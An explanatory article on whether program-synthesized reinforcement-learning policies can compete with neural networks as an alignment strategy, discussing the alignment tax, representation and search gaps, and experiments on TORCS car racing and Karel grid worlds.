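# Program-synthesized policies as an alignment strategy: how well they compete with neural agents

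## What a readable policy must achieve to be competitive

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In most current work on simulated driving, games and robots, the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule. A programmatic policy is written as source code or as an expression in a small formal language, and an algorithm usually finds it by searching for code that performs well. The field largely dates from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), whose program drove a simulated race car more slowly than the network it imitated. Programmatic policies are attractive for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because people could read a machine's rules before it acts on them. That is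 worth little unless programs perform nearly as well as the networks they would replace, at a cost developers will pay.

### Terms, with a thermostat as the example

Take a heater whose power runs from 0 to 1, and this invented policy for it:

```
if temperature < 19: heater = 0.8
else if temperature < 21: heater = 0.3
else: heater = 0
```

A simulator runs the heater through a winter day in steps of one minute. After each step it issues a reward, a number that rises with comfort and falls with the power used. The total over the day (one episode) is the return, the usual measure of how well a policy performs. Papers often write it as an expected, discounted sum,

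R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The E takes the average over whatever is random, such as the weather.

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to maximize this number. It works because a small change in the weights makes a small change in behavior, so the training algorithm can use calculus to work out which way to adjust them. In a program, a small change can make a large change in behavior. For example, changing the first "<" in the thermostat to ">" makes the heater run at 0.8 when the house is above 19 degrees and at only 0.3 when it is colder. The return changes irregularly as the program's text changes, so an algorithm has to search among separate candidates instead of improving one through small adjustments.

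To limit that search, researchers choose a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language, defined by a grammar, whose operations suit one kind of task. Two rules are enough for the thermostat: a program is either "heater = number" or "if temperature < number then program else program". Applying these rules repeatedly yields infinitely many programs, including the one above, but none that uses the time of day. A sketch narrows the search further by fixing the program's form. It is a partly written program or a restricted grammar, for instance the three lines above with their five numbers left blank. Verma and colleagues' sketch for their racing program allowed it to switch between PID controllers, standard feedback rules that combine the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The search had to find the numbers and the conditions for switching.

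Even so, scoring every candidate by its return is slow and gives the search little guidance. Many methods therefore train a network first and use it as a neural oracle, a source of good actions for the program to copy. If e is the program and N the network, the search of Verma and colleagues minimizes

d(N, e) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖,

the difference between their actions, summed over a set of recorded situations h. Comparing two actions in one situation is a far simpler task than working out which of a day's 1,440 actions spoiled the total. Fitting a simpler policy to a trained network in this way is called distillation. It has a trap. A poor imitation may let the room cool to 12 degrees, and the recordings contain no advice for 12 degrees, because the network never let the room get that cold. So the method runs the candidate program, collects the network's preferred action in each situation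 the program reached, adds those pairs to the set and searches again.

### What readability buys, and for which use

Anyone who reads the thermostat's program can see that it ignores the time of day. An owner who finds the house too warm can change 21 to 20 and know that the rest of the rule stays the same, whereas retraining a network may change its behavior in situations nobody thought to test. One can also prove that the program never sets the heater above 0.8, because one of its three branches runs whatever the sensor reads, and none of them exceeds that value.

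Proofs of this kind also work on programs found by search. Verma and colleagues (2018) showed that their racing program's acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03 as long as two sensor readings stay within their normal ranges. They conceded that the bound was of little use in that simulator, which clips commands to a preset range anyway. They knew of no tool that could verify the rival neural network in reasonable time. It had three layers of 600 units, and the best-known verifier had handled networks at most 300 units wide. The same team's follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), used an off-the-shelf solver to prove in 0.49 seconds that a program's commands change smoothly.

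Such guarantees are narrower than they may sound. The thermostat's bound applies to the command, not to the room's temperature. Whether the house stays above 16 degrees depends on its walls and windows, so proving that it will would require a model of the house. A readable rule can also be a bad one. Reading a program shows what it will do, but someone still has to judge whether that is wanted. A program of ten thousand lines may be too long for a reader to understand at all.

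A readable program can be used to act or to audit. When it acts, the program itself controls the heater or the car, and whatever people prove about the text holds for the behavior, provided the hardware executes it faithfully. When it audits, a network stays in control, and people study a program distilled from it to learn what the network is likely to do. An auditing program needs fidelity, which means agreement with the network's actions, above all in the rare situations where a mistake would be serious, but it need not achieve a high return. A program that matches the network in 99 percent of situations could miss exactly the ones an auditor cares about, and a proof about the program does not carry over to the network. Acting therefore offers stronger assurance, but it also makes performance depend on the program.

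### The alignment tax and two tests of competitiveness

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the safer option. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, used the term in a 2019 talk that he later posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and he credited the notion to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry quotes his definition of the tax from the talk, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on an online forum for AI safety, counts developer time, extra computation and lost performance. With no tax, it says, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and with the maximum tax the aligned system has lost all its performance.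 Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of development and from the delay before deployment, and warns that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear much of a tax.

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this concern into two tests. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger also asks two questions about alignment: whether the training objective is a good one, and whether the trained system actually pursues it. He insists on competitiveness because doing nothing, though perfectly safe, wouldn't help if others built the unsafe system anyway, as he expects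 they would.

Hubinger's tests apply well to program synthesis, although it is not among his eleven proposals and he left out approaches that abandon machine learning altogether. For a programmatic policy, training competitiveness depends mostly on how many candidate programs, environment steps (single actions in the simulator), language-model calls or hours it takes to find the program. A method that relies on a neural oracle starts at a disadvantage because the developer must train the network and then search for a program that copies it, which can never take less work than training the network alone. Easier checking afterward may make up for some of this extra work.

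Performance competitiveness corresponds to the return gap, the difference in return between the best neural policy and the program found by search. The match is loose because Hubinger was thinking of the economic roles that general AI might fill, while return measures performance on one task under one scoring rule. The importance of a gap also depends on the use, since lapping 10 percent slower makes a car useless to a racing team but would hardly matter to a bus company. No benchmark of this kind settles the further dispute over whether programs could govern general-purpose agents at all. Still, a program that falls far short of the neural policy in a simple simulator is a poor candidate for harder tasks.

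When developers use the program to audit the network, the network still acts, so there is no loss of return. They pay for the distillation and for the hours people spend reading the program.

### Where the lost return comes from

A program can fall short because its language cannot express a better one, or because the search failed to find the better one that the language does contain. The return gap splits accordingly:

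return gap = (best neural return − return of the best program in the language) + (return of that best program − return of the program found).

The first bracketed quantity is the representation gap, and the second is the search gap. Suppose the best neural thermostat earns 95 points a day, partly because it starts heating before dawn. No program in the two-rule language can do that, since the language has no clock. The best program in that language earns 80, and the search finds one that earns 78. If the language gains a clock, an outdoor sensor and arithmetic, its best program earns 93, but the search has many more candidates to consider and finds one that earns only 70.

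| Language | Best neural return | Best program | Program found | Representation gap | Search gap | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature only | 95 | 80 | 78 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| With clock, outdoor sensor and arithmetic | 95 | 93 | 70 | 2 | 23 | 25 |

The richer language produced the worse thermostat, even though it contains every program in the poorer one. Its best program therefore cannot be worse, so the representation gap shrinks or stays the same. The search gap has a strong tendency to grow, though it does not always do so, because there are many more programs to search. If a program has ten positions and each allows five choices, there are about ten million possible programs. With ten choices, there are ten billion.

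In 2018, Verma and colleagues removed the sketch and let the search range over their whole policy language. In twelve hours it found no program that could complete a single lap, even though the language contained every program the sketch allowed, including the ones that had already finished the race.

Some additions to a language make the search easier. The 2019 language of Verma and colleagues treats a whole PID controller as one building block, so good programs are shorter and the search finds them sooner. Language models that write code may also make rich languages easier to search. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025), a search guided by such a model worked in Python, which is far richer than any DSL. After 21 rounds it found breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths through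 a maze. The method presumably appeared many times in the model's training data, so it is less clear how much such models would help with tasks that have no textbook answer.

The literature uses related terms in slightly different senses. Verma and colleagues (2019) use "distillation gap" for cases where copying a network yields a highly suboptimal program. Rajabpour and colleagues use "representation gap", which they trace to a 2021 paper by Qiu and Zhu, for a language's inability to express the oracle's policy. This is not quite the same as lost return, because a thermostat that cannot copy all of a network's actions may still keep the house just as comfortable with different ones.

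Experiments usually measure only the best neural return and the return of the program found, which gives the sum of the search gap and the representation gap but not the size of each. The best program in a language of any size is unknown. If a longer search or a human expert produces a better program in the same language, the improvement was part of the search gap. The distinction matters to a developer with a budget because more computing time can close a search gap but not a representation gap.

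The search gap cannot be negative. The representation gap can, because training a network is a search too and sometimes a bad one.

### Baselines that distort the gap

A measured gap between a program and a neural policy means less when the neural policy is weak. In the 2019 racing experiments of Verma and colleagues, two widely used training algorithms never produced a network that could finish the tracks, and the comparison relied on a third, whose networks crashed in most runs on two of the five tracks. Beating these networks shows that a program can do the task, but doesn't show that neural networks can't.

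Programs and networks may also receive different information. When Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined earlier claims that programs handle unfamiliar situations better than networks, they found comparisons in which the network received a map of an entire grid world and the program received only the cells next to the agent. The extra detail gave the network more chances to learn accidental patterns. With the narrower view and a simpler design, networks did much better on large grids. The reward matters as well. Networks that had learned to race at full speed crashed on new tracks, but after the researchers halved the weight on forward speed, most of the networks that learned the training track could also drive the new ones.

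The comparison also depends on which runs a paper reports, because training and search both involve chance and repeated attempts may produce different policies. Verma and colleagues repeated each racing experiment 25 times, counted a crash as an infinitely long lap and reported the median, which describes a typical attempt. Rajabpour and colleagues ran 30 attempts with their cautious networks on one track and averaged the lap times of only the 13 that had learned to complete a lap. Under Verma and colleagues' 2019 rule, the median would have been a crash, because more than half of the attempts failed. Reporting only the best attempt makes a method look better still, but it can be fair, since a developer needs only one good policy to deploy. It is fair if both sides get the same number of attempts, the resources spent on failed attempts count toward the search total, and the chosen policy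 repeats its score in episodes that were not used to select it.

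## Car racing in TORCS: slower laps and fewer crashes

The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS) is a free racing game with detailed car physics, which researchers have long used to compare controllers. According to the competition manual *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), a controller receives sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time and responds with commands for the steering wheel and pedals. In their 2018 experiments, Verma and colleagues used 29 sensors and let each controller set the steering and acceleration of a car driving alone. Nineteen of the sensors are range finders, which measure the distance to the track's edge in different directions. Of the other ten, only RPM and TrackPos appear in the program below. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. TrackPos is the car's offset from the center line, which is 0 on the line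 and passes 1 or −1 when the car leaves the track (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2018).

### The program that drives the car

On Aalborg, the harder of their two training tracks, Verma and colleagues' search found this acceleration program, shown here in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001: acceleration = PID(RPM, target 0.44)
else:                         acceleration = PID(RPM, target 0.40)
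```

A separate one-line program steers the car with PID(TrackPos, target 0), which pulls it back toward the center line.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of the feedback rule. For a sensor reading x and a target t,

PID(x, t) = c₁(t − x) + c₂ Σ(t − x) + c₃(previous x − x).

The sum covers the last five readings. The last term reduces the response when the reading is already moving toward its target. For acceleration on Aalborg, the three constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. Suppose the engine speed has risen by 0.001 at each step and is now 0.400. On the center line, the rule gives 0.159 + 0.002 − 0.049 = 0.112, so the car keeps accelerating gently. Away from the line, the target is 0.40, so the present error is zero. The rule then gives about −0.05, and the car stops accelerating.

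Anyone who reads this program can predict much of how the car will race. The program uses none of the range finders, so the car can't slow down before a bend or speed up when the road ahead is clear. It holds a nearly constant engine speed, which has to be low enough for the tightest bend on the track. The higher target makes little difference, because a car can stay close enough to the center line to meet the first condition only after it has settled on a straight. Aalborg is 10 meters wide according to TORCS's *Tracks*, the simulator's list of circuits, so the car has to be within five millimeters of the line.

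### How the search finds it

Verma and colleagues named their method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). It works in six steps:

1. An algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous commands such as steering, trains a network on one track. The network drives a lap, and the method records the sensor readings and commands at every step.
2. The method enumerates templates, which are programs that fit the sketch but have blanks in place of constants. It tries shorter templates first.
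3. Bayesian optimization fills in the blanks. This technique estimates from past trials which untried constants are most promising and tests those next. It looks for constants that bring the program's commands as close as possible to the network's.
4. The method races the best imitations in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward.
5. That program drives a lap, and the method adds the network's preferred command at each point to the recordings.
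6. The method rewrites parts of the program, fits new constants to the enlarged recordings and keeps the closest imitation. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until the reward stops improving.

The search could nest up to five if-statements. When two programs' lap times were within a second of each other, it chose the program with fewer if-statements.

Verma and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which were necessary, allowing each search twelve hours. The table gives the average lap time over a three-lap race, in minutes and seconds, and the average reward per time step. The easy track is CG-Speedway-1.

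| Controller | Easy track, lap time | Easy track, reward | Aalborg, lap time | Aalborg, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG network | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS, no if-statements | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| NDPS, no network to imitate | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | no finisher | – |
| NDPS, no added states (step 5) | no finisher | – | no finisher | – |
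| NDPS, no sketch | no finisher | – | no finisher | – |

Without a network to imitate, the search found only a very slow program for the easy track and none that could finish on Aalborg. When the researchers left out step 5 or the sketch, no program completed a lap on either track. The if-statements saved only 0.04 seconds on the easy track and about six seconds on Aalborg, which is expected because their condition holds only within millimeters of the center line.

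### Lap time and reward give different gaps

On the easy track, the program's lap took 13.4 percent longer than the network's, but its reward was only 2.6 percent lower. On Aalborg, its lap took 44.9 percent longer and its reward was 22.9 percent lower. The program therefore seems much more competitive when judged by reward than by lap time.

The difference comes from what the reward counts. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by an overlapping team, gives this formula for TORCS:

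r = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |TrackPos|,

where V is the car's speed and θ is the angle between the car and the track. The formula rewards speed along the track and subtracts for moving sideways or driving away from the center. A car doing 100 kilometers per hour straight along the center line earns 100. One doing 120, pointing three degrees off and 15 percent of the way to the edge, earns only about 96.

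The lap times suggest that the program made up for much of its lost speed by losing fewer points to penalties. The easy track is 2.06 kilometers long, so the network averaged about 137 kilometers per hour and the program about 120. If the reward also measures speed in kilometers per hour, penalties took about 18 points from the network and only about 5 from the program. The program also steered more steadily, which fits this estimate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the network's steering commands was 0.60 on the easy track and 0.90 on Aalborg, compared with 0.13 and 0.25 for the program. At 0.90, the network spent most of the race turning the wheel almost fully one way or the other. A better-trained network would probably drive more smoothly and faster, in which case these figures understate the gap between programs and the best neural policies.

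Averaging the reward per time step also affects the comparison, because a slower car collects rewards for longer. Adding up the rewards over a lap instead would have put the program ahead of the network on both tracks.

The program search probably caused some of the gap. In an appendix, Verma and colleagues (2018) tested NDPS on three simpler control tasks, including CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. On CartPole, the network scored 197.53 out of 200. The program scored 143.21 when Bayesian optimization chose its constants and 183.15 when a logic solver chose them. Both programs came from the same language, so the search accounts for at least 40 of the 54 points the weaker one lost. The solver did not scale well to continuous commands, and the racing experiments used only Bayesian optimization. The racing sketch also allowed conditions on any sensor, so it included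 programs that lower the engine speed when a range finder detects a bend, but the search did not find a good one.

### New tracks and broken sensors

The slower program was much harder to crash. Verma and colleagues (2018) made the RPM and TrackPos sensors fail at random, choosing these two because the program depended on them. When each reading had a 50 percent chance of going missing, the network crashed after 21 meters on the easy track and the program after 1,976, nearly a full lap. On Aalborg, the network crashed after 71 meters and the program after 1,477.

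Both controllers also raced on four tracks that neither had trained on. The program finished on all four and the network on none, although on Ruudskogen the network covered 3,232 of the track's 3,274 meters before it crashed. The program largely kept its training pace on the new tracks. After training on Aalborg, it averaged about 59 kilometers per hour both there and on Ruudskogen. The network had learned to drive Aalborg at about 85 kilometers per hour.

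### PROPEL: speeding up a safe controller

NDPS copies a finished network, which may drive in ways that no short program can reproduce. Verma and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with PROPEL, short for Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning. PROPEL starts with a program π and trains a network f to make small corrections to it. The combined policy is

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where s is the current situation and λ is a small constant that limits the corrections. While DDPG trains f, the program stays fixed. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates h, discards the network and starts again from the new program. The combined policy never moves far from something the language can express, so each imitation should lose less.

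The paper also proves a bound on the search gap. If J is a policy's expected cost, π₁ to π_T are the programs from T rounds, and π* is the best program in the language, then on average

(1/T) Σ J(πₜ) − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

Here ε bounds the error in each imitation, while σ and β measure the noise and the systematic error in the network's training signal. More rounds shrink the 1/T term, and the other errors do not accumulate from round to round. However, the proof assumes that the cost is convex, meaning the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving often violates this assumption, since a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths hits it.

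Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks, giving every method 25 training runs per track. One version produced programs built from PID controllers, and another produced regression trees, which choose numerical commands through a series of yes-or-no tests on the sensor readings. They compared these with the DDPG networks and with NDPS and VIPER, two methods that copy those networks. VIPER does this by fitting a decision tree to the network. Each cell gives the median lap time in seconds and the percentage of runs that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

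| Track | DDPG | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.82 (24%) | 108.25 (24%) | 83.60 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) | 78.33 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.71 (28%) | 126.80 (28%) | 87.53 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.06 (40%) | 163.25 (40%) | 110.57 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) | 109.83 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 124.58 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) |
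| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 256.59 (16%) | 236.01 (36%) |

These times are not comparable with the 2018 results. The G-Track used here is 3,186 meters long, which matches G Track 2 on TORCS's track list, not the 2018 paper's easy track. The 2019 controllers could also brake, and the researchers recorded the best of three laps instead of the average.

PROPEL's PID programs were 19, 33 and 46 percent slower than DDPG on the three tracks where the typical network finished. Its trees were slightly faster than DDPG on G-Track, 10 seconds faster on E-Road and 9 percent slower on Aalborg. They also usually finished the two tracks on which most networks crashed.

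Comparing median lap times favors the trees, though, because a crash counts as an infinitely slow lap. On Aalborg, 10 of the 25 networks crashed, so the median run was the third slowest of the 15 that finished. A developer who trained several networks and kept the best would get a faster car than the median network in the table. PROPEL produces a working car much more reliably, but the trees' half-second lead on G-Track does not show that they can outpace a well-trained network.

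PROPEL and NDPS use similar languages, so comparing their programs shows roughly how much return a better search can recover. On G-Track, PROPEL closed about half of the gap between NDPS and DDPG. On Aalborg it closed about a quarter, and on E-Road a fifth. Some of this gain came from fewer crashes in the median. The improvement was larger on two simpler tasks. In Pendulum, where the controller swings a pendulum upright, the network scored −132.70, the NDPS program −435.71 and the PROPEL program −187.71, which closes 82 percent of the gap. In Mountain-Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, PROPEL closed 95 percent. The NDPS programs scored poorly on these two tasks mostly because of the search, not the language.

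Unlike the DDPG networks, PROPEL started from a hand-written PID controller. This controller never crashed on any of the five tracks, but it took between 244 and 403 seconds per lap, averaging less than 40 kilometers per hour. The appendix to Verma and colleagues' 2019 paper reports what happened when PROPEL started from DDPG networks instead. Both versions of PROPEL then crashed in 68 percent of runs on Ruudskogen and 92 percent on Alpine-2, the same rates as DDPG. On E-Road and Aalborg, however, the PID programs that started from DDPG were faster than those that started from the hand-written controller, with lap times of 108.06 seconds against 119.17 on E-Road and 140.48 against 147.28 on Aalborg. The hand-written controller did not always make PROPEL faster, but it did make it reliable on the hard tracks, so a developer without a safe starting controller should not expect the same results.

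Verma and colleagues also raced each controller on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. The typical PID program completed the test track in 10 pairs, the typical tree in 5 and the typical network in 2. Part of the networks' deficit arose in training, since most networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2 could not complete even the track they had trained on. In the 12 pairs where controllers trained on one of the other three tracks, the typical PID program finished in 5, the typical tree in 3 and the typical network in 2. The trees were about as fast as the networks and transferred only slightly better. When networks did transfer, they were faster than the PID programs. After training on Aalborg, the networks lapped G-Track in 91 seconds and the PID programs in 201.

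### A cautious network also transfers

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the 2018 programs transferred well because they drove slowly, not because they were programs. To test this in 2025, they halved β, the weight on forward speed in the DDPG networks' reward:

r = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|,

where d is the car's distance from the center line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. If d runs from 0 at the center to 1 at the edge, as TrackPos does, a car pointing straight ahead earns V(β − |d|). With β = 1, going faster increases the reward anywhere on the track. With β = 0.5 it does so only in the middle half of the track, and nearer the edge each extra unit of speed lowers the reward. A car that takes bends too fast tends to run wide, so the cautious reward teaches the network to slow down for them.

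Thirteen of 30 cautious networks learned to complete the easy track. Of those, ten (76 percent in the paper) also finished G-Track-2 and nine (69 percent) finished E-Road. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, but all four finished both new tracks. The next table compares their average lap times with the 2018 results. Indented names are tracks the controllers had not trained on.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious networks that finished |
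|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| – G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 |
| – E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| – Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 |
| – Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 |

On the easy track, the cautious networks gave up speed to transfer, and their laps were even slower than the program's. On Aalborg, they were 14 seconds faster than the program and transferred just as well, so the program was slower there than it needed to be.

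The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for the original network from the 2018 paper instead of training such networks again, and their own training settings may have differed in other ways. Many of the cautious networks never learned their training track, but a developer can discard those after one test lap. Failures on new roads are harder to screen out. Four of the 13 usable networks crashed on E-Road, whereas the NDPS program finished there in all three of its runs. Three runs are too few to establish an advantage, because a program that crashed on E-Road as often as the cautious networks did would still finish all three about one time in three.

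The revised version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data), explains the result with two conditions for generalization. The representation must be able to express a policy that works in new situations, and the search must be able to find it. In TORCS, both programs and neural networks met the first condition. The original reward trained the networks toward fast policies that failed elsewhere, while the NDPS search never found programs fast enough to have this problem.

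Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring to new tracks if a better search made them faster on their training tracks. They did not test this, but the results for the 2019 trees are consistent with it. The trees matched the networks' speed and lost most of the PID programs' advantage on new tracks. If the conjecture is right, the programs succeeded on new tracks partly because they drove slowly, and a developer who makes them faster cannot count on keeping that success.

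## Karel grid worlds: an early lead for programs that better baselines reduced

Karel is a simulated robot from Richard Pattis's 1981 programming textbook. It moves around a walled grid and can pick up and put down objects called markers. Its language has loops, which the TORCS programs lacked, so a short program can produce a long and varied sequence of actions. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Karel to compare programs with neural networks in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. Their programs scored at least as well as the networks on five of six tasks, and on two tasks the programs kept working on much larger grids. Other researchers then found better programs for the same tasks, and eventually better networks.

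### The language and a program written in it

The robot can move forward one cell, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. It can test whether the cell ahead, to its left or to its right is clear, and whether its own cell holds a marker. The DSL combines these actions and tests with "if", "else", "while" and "repeat", which runs a block up to 19 times. It has no variables or subroutines, so a program's only memory is its current position in the code, including how many repetitions remain. Most of the searches described below limit a program to about 45 symbols.

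In a task called DoorKey, a wall divides the grid into two rooms. The robot must pick up a marker in the left room (the key), which opens a door in the wall, and then put a marker down on the goal in the right room. Each half of the task earns 0.5. GPT-4 wrote the following program, shown here in simplified notation, for Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*:

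```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
pickMarker
turnLeft
while noMarkersPresent:
    if frontIsClear: move
    else: turnLeft
putMarker
```

Here is one of their layouts, in which R is the robot (facing right), K is the key, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
# # # # # # # #
# . . . # . G #
# . . . # . . #
# . . . # . . #
# . R . # . . #
# . K . # . . #
# . . . # . . #
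# # # # # # # #
```

The robot's cell is empty and the cell ahead is clear, so it moves one cell to the right and reaches the dividing wall. It turns left there and at every corner, circling the room counterclockwise along the walls. It started directly above the key, and every lap takes it past the key's other three sides, but it never steps onto the key. The first loop runs until the episode times out, and the return is 0.

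A reader can see why the program fails from its text, without running it. The robot turns only at walls, so after its first straight run it visits only the cells around the edge of the room. Those cells make up 14 of the room's 18, so the key lies on one of them in most layouts. Even when it does, the robot may walk past the open door, because the program never tests whether the cell to its right is clear.

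### From embeddings back to program text

Trivedi and colleagues wanted to search for such programs using nothing but the return. When they trained a network to write programs one symbol at a time, it did poorly on most tasks. Their alternative, LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis), works in four steps:

1. Generate 50,000 random programs that have nothing to do with any task, and train on 35,000 of them.
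2. Train one network to convert a program into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to convert the vector back into a program. The training also pushes programs that make the robot behave alike toward nearby vectors.
3. For a given task, sample a batch of vectors, convert them into programs and run each one.
4. Shift the sampling toward the vectors whose programs scored best, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

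Liu, Yu and colleagues list settings with batches of 16 to 64 programs. If the embedding works as intended, a small change to a vector makes a small change in behavior, which restores some of the smoothness that makes networks easy to train.

LEAPS has trouble producing programs longer or more complex than those it trained on. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called HPRL, which builds an embedding from a million random programs, then trains a network to choose five short programs from it in sequence. The network receives the reward each program earned, so it can learn which ones helped. In the 2024 rerun by Liu, Yu and colleagues, training took between 50,000 and five million such choices, depending on the task.

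HPRL gives up some readability for this. The network observes the whole grid before each choice, so it may assemble different programs for different layouts, and reading one program does not necessarily reveal the whole policy.

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, dropped the embedding and searched the program text directly by hill climbing. Their method starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each with one randomly chosen part replaced. It runs every variant on 16 layouts and continues from the best one if its return is higher than the current program's. Otherwise it restarts from a new random program. Each search tested up to a million programs, or 16 million episodes.

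The table gives the average returns of all three methods, on a scale where 1 means complete success. Liu, Hu and colleagues designed the last four tasks as a harder set.

| Task | Goal | LEAPS | HPRL | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Reach a marker on a staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | Reach a marker in a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | Add a marker to each marked cell in the bottom row | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
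| FourCorner | Put a marker in each corner | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | Pick up a marker from every cell | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | Pick up ten markers in a house with many rooms | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Fetch the key, then put a marker on the goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | Visit every cell without revisiting any | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | Put one marker in every cell | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
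| Snake | Reach 20 markers without hitting a growing tail | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The LEAPS and HPRL figures for the harder set come from Liu, Hu and colleagues. Carvalho and colleagues quote slightly higher Snake scores, 0.23 for LEAPS and 0.33 for HPRL, but these are still far below hill climbing's score.

HPRL solved the original six tasks and none of the harder four. Hill climbing also solved Seeder and came closer on the other three. Its best runs produced programs that scored 1.00 on DoorKey and Snake, so the language can express a complete solution to both, at least for the layouts tested. Its average scores on these two tasks were lower because the search didn't always find such programs, and more restarts could help. On OneStroke, the best program that Carvalho and colleagues print scored 0.953, so it is unclear whether the language can express a perfect one.

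LEAPS's search also missed better programs in its own embedding. On DoorKey, it never scored above 0.5, the reward for picking up the key. Carvalho and colleagues converted a good hill-climbing program into a vector, searched nearby, and found a program that scored 0.72. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to edit LEAPS programs for TopOff, FourCorner and Harvester by hand, and three edits raised the average reward by 97 percent.

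The embedding did not even make behavior change more smoothly. To test this, Carvalho and colleagues compared the actions that a program and its altered version produce from the same starting layout:

similarity = number of matching actions before the first difference ÷ length of the longer sequence.

If two programs each produce four actions and first differ at the third, their similarity is 0.5. Random edits to the program text, which require no training, preserved behavior about as well as small changes to the embedding vectors. The researchers then ran hill climbing from 10,000 random starting points in each space. On every task, searches in the text were at least as likely as searches in the embedding to reach a given return, and often much more likely. Generating a variant took about 2 milliseconds in the text and 29 in the embedding.

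### Starting from a language model's guess

Hill climbing starts from random programs, most of which are useless. LLM-GS, the method of Liu, Yu and colleagues, starts from programs that GPT-4 writes based on a description of the robot and the task. GPT-4 writes each program in Python first and then translates it into Karel's language, because it often made grammatical errors when it wrote in that language directly. On Snake, only 30 percent of the programs it wrote directly would run, compared with 99 percent of those it wrote in Python first.

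Before any search, the best of a few dozen GPT-4 proposals scored 1.00 on StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorner, and outscored LEAPS on seven of the ten tasks. However, they averaged only 0.63 on DoorKey, 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake. GPT-4 could describe the two stages of DoorKey, but its programs often failed to make the robot search the rooms properly, as in the example above.

LLM-GS improves the proposals by hill climbing, with a number of variants k that grows as the search continues:

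k = 32^(1−r) × 2048^r,

where r rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget of a million programs. After the first thousand, r is 0.5 and k is 256. The reasoning is that a good starting program may need only a few changes, while a stubborn task needs a wider search. The exact schedule mattered little, as eight versions of it performed about equally well.

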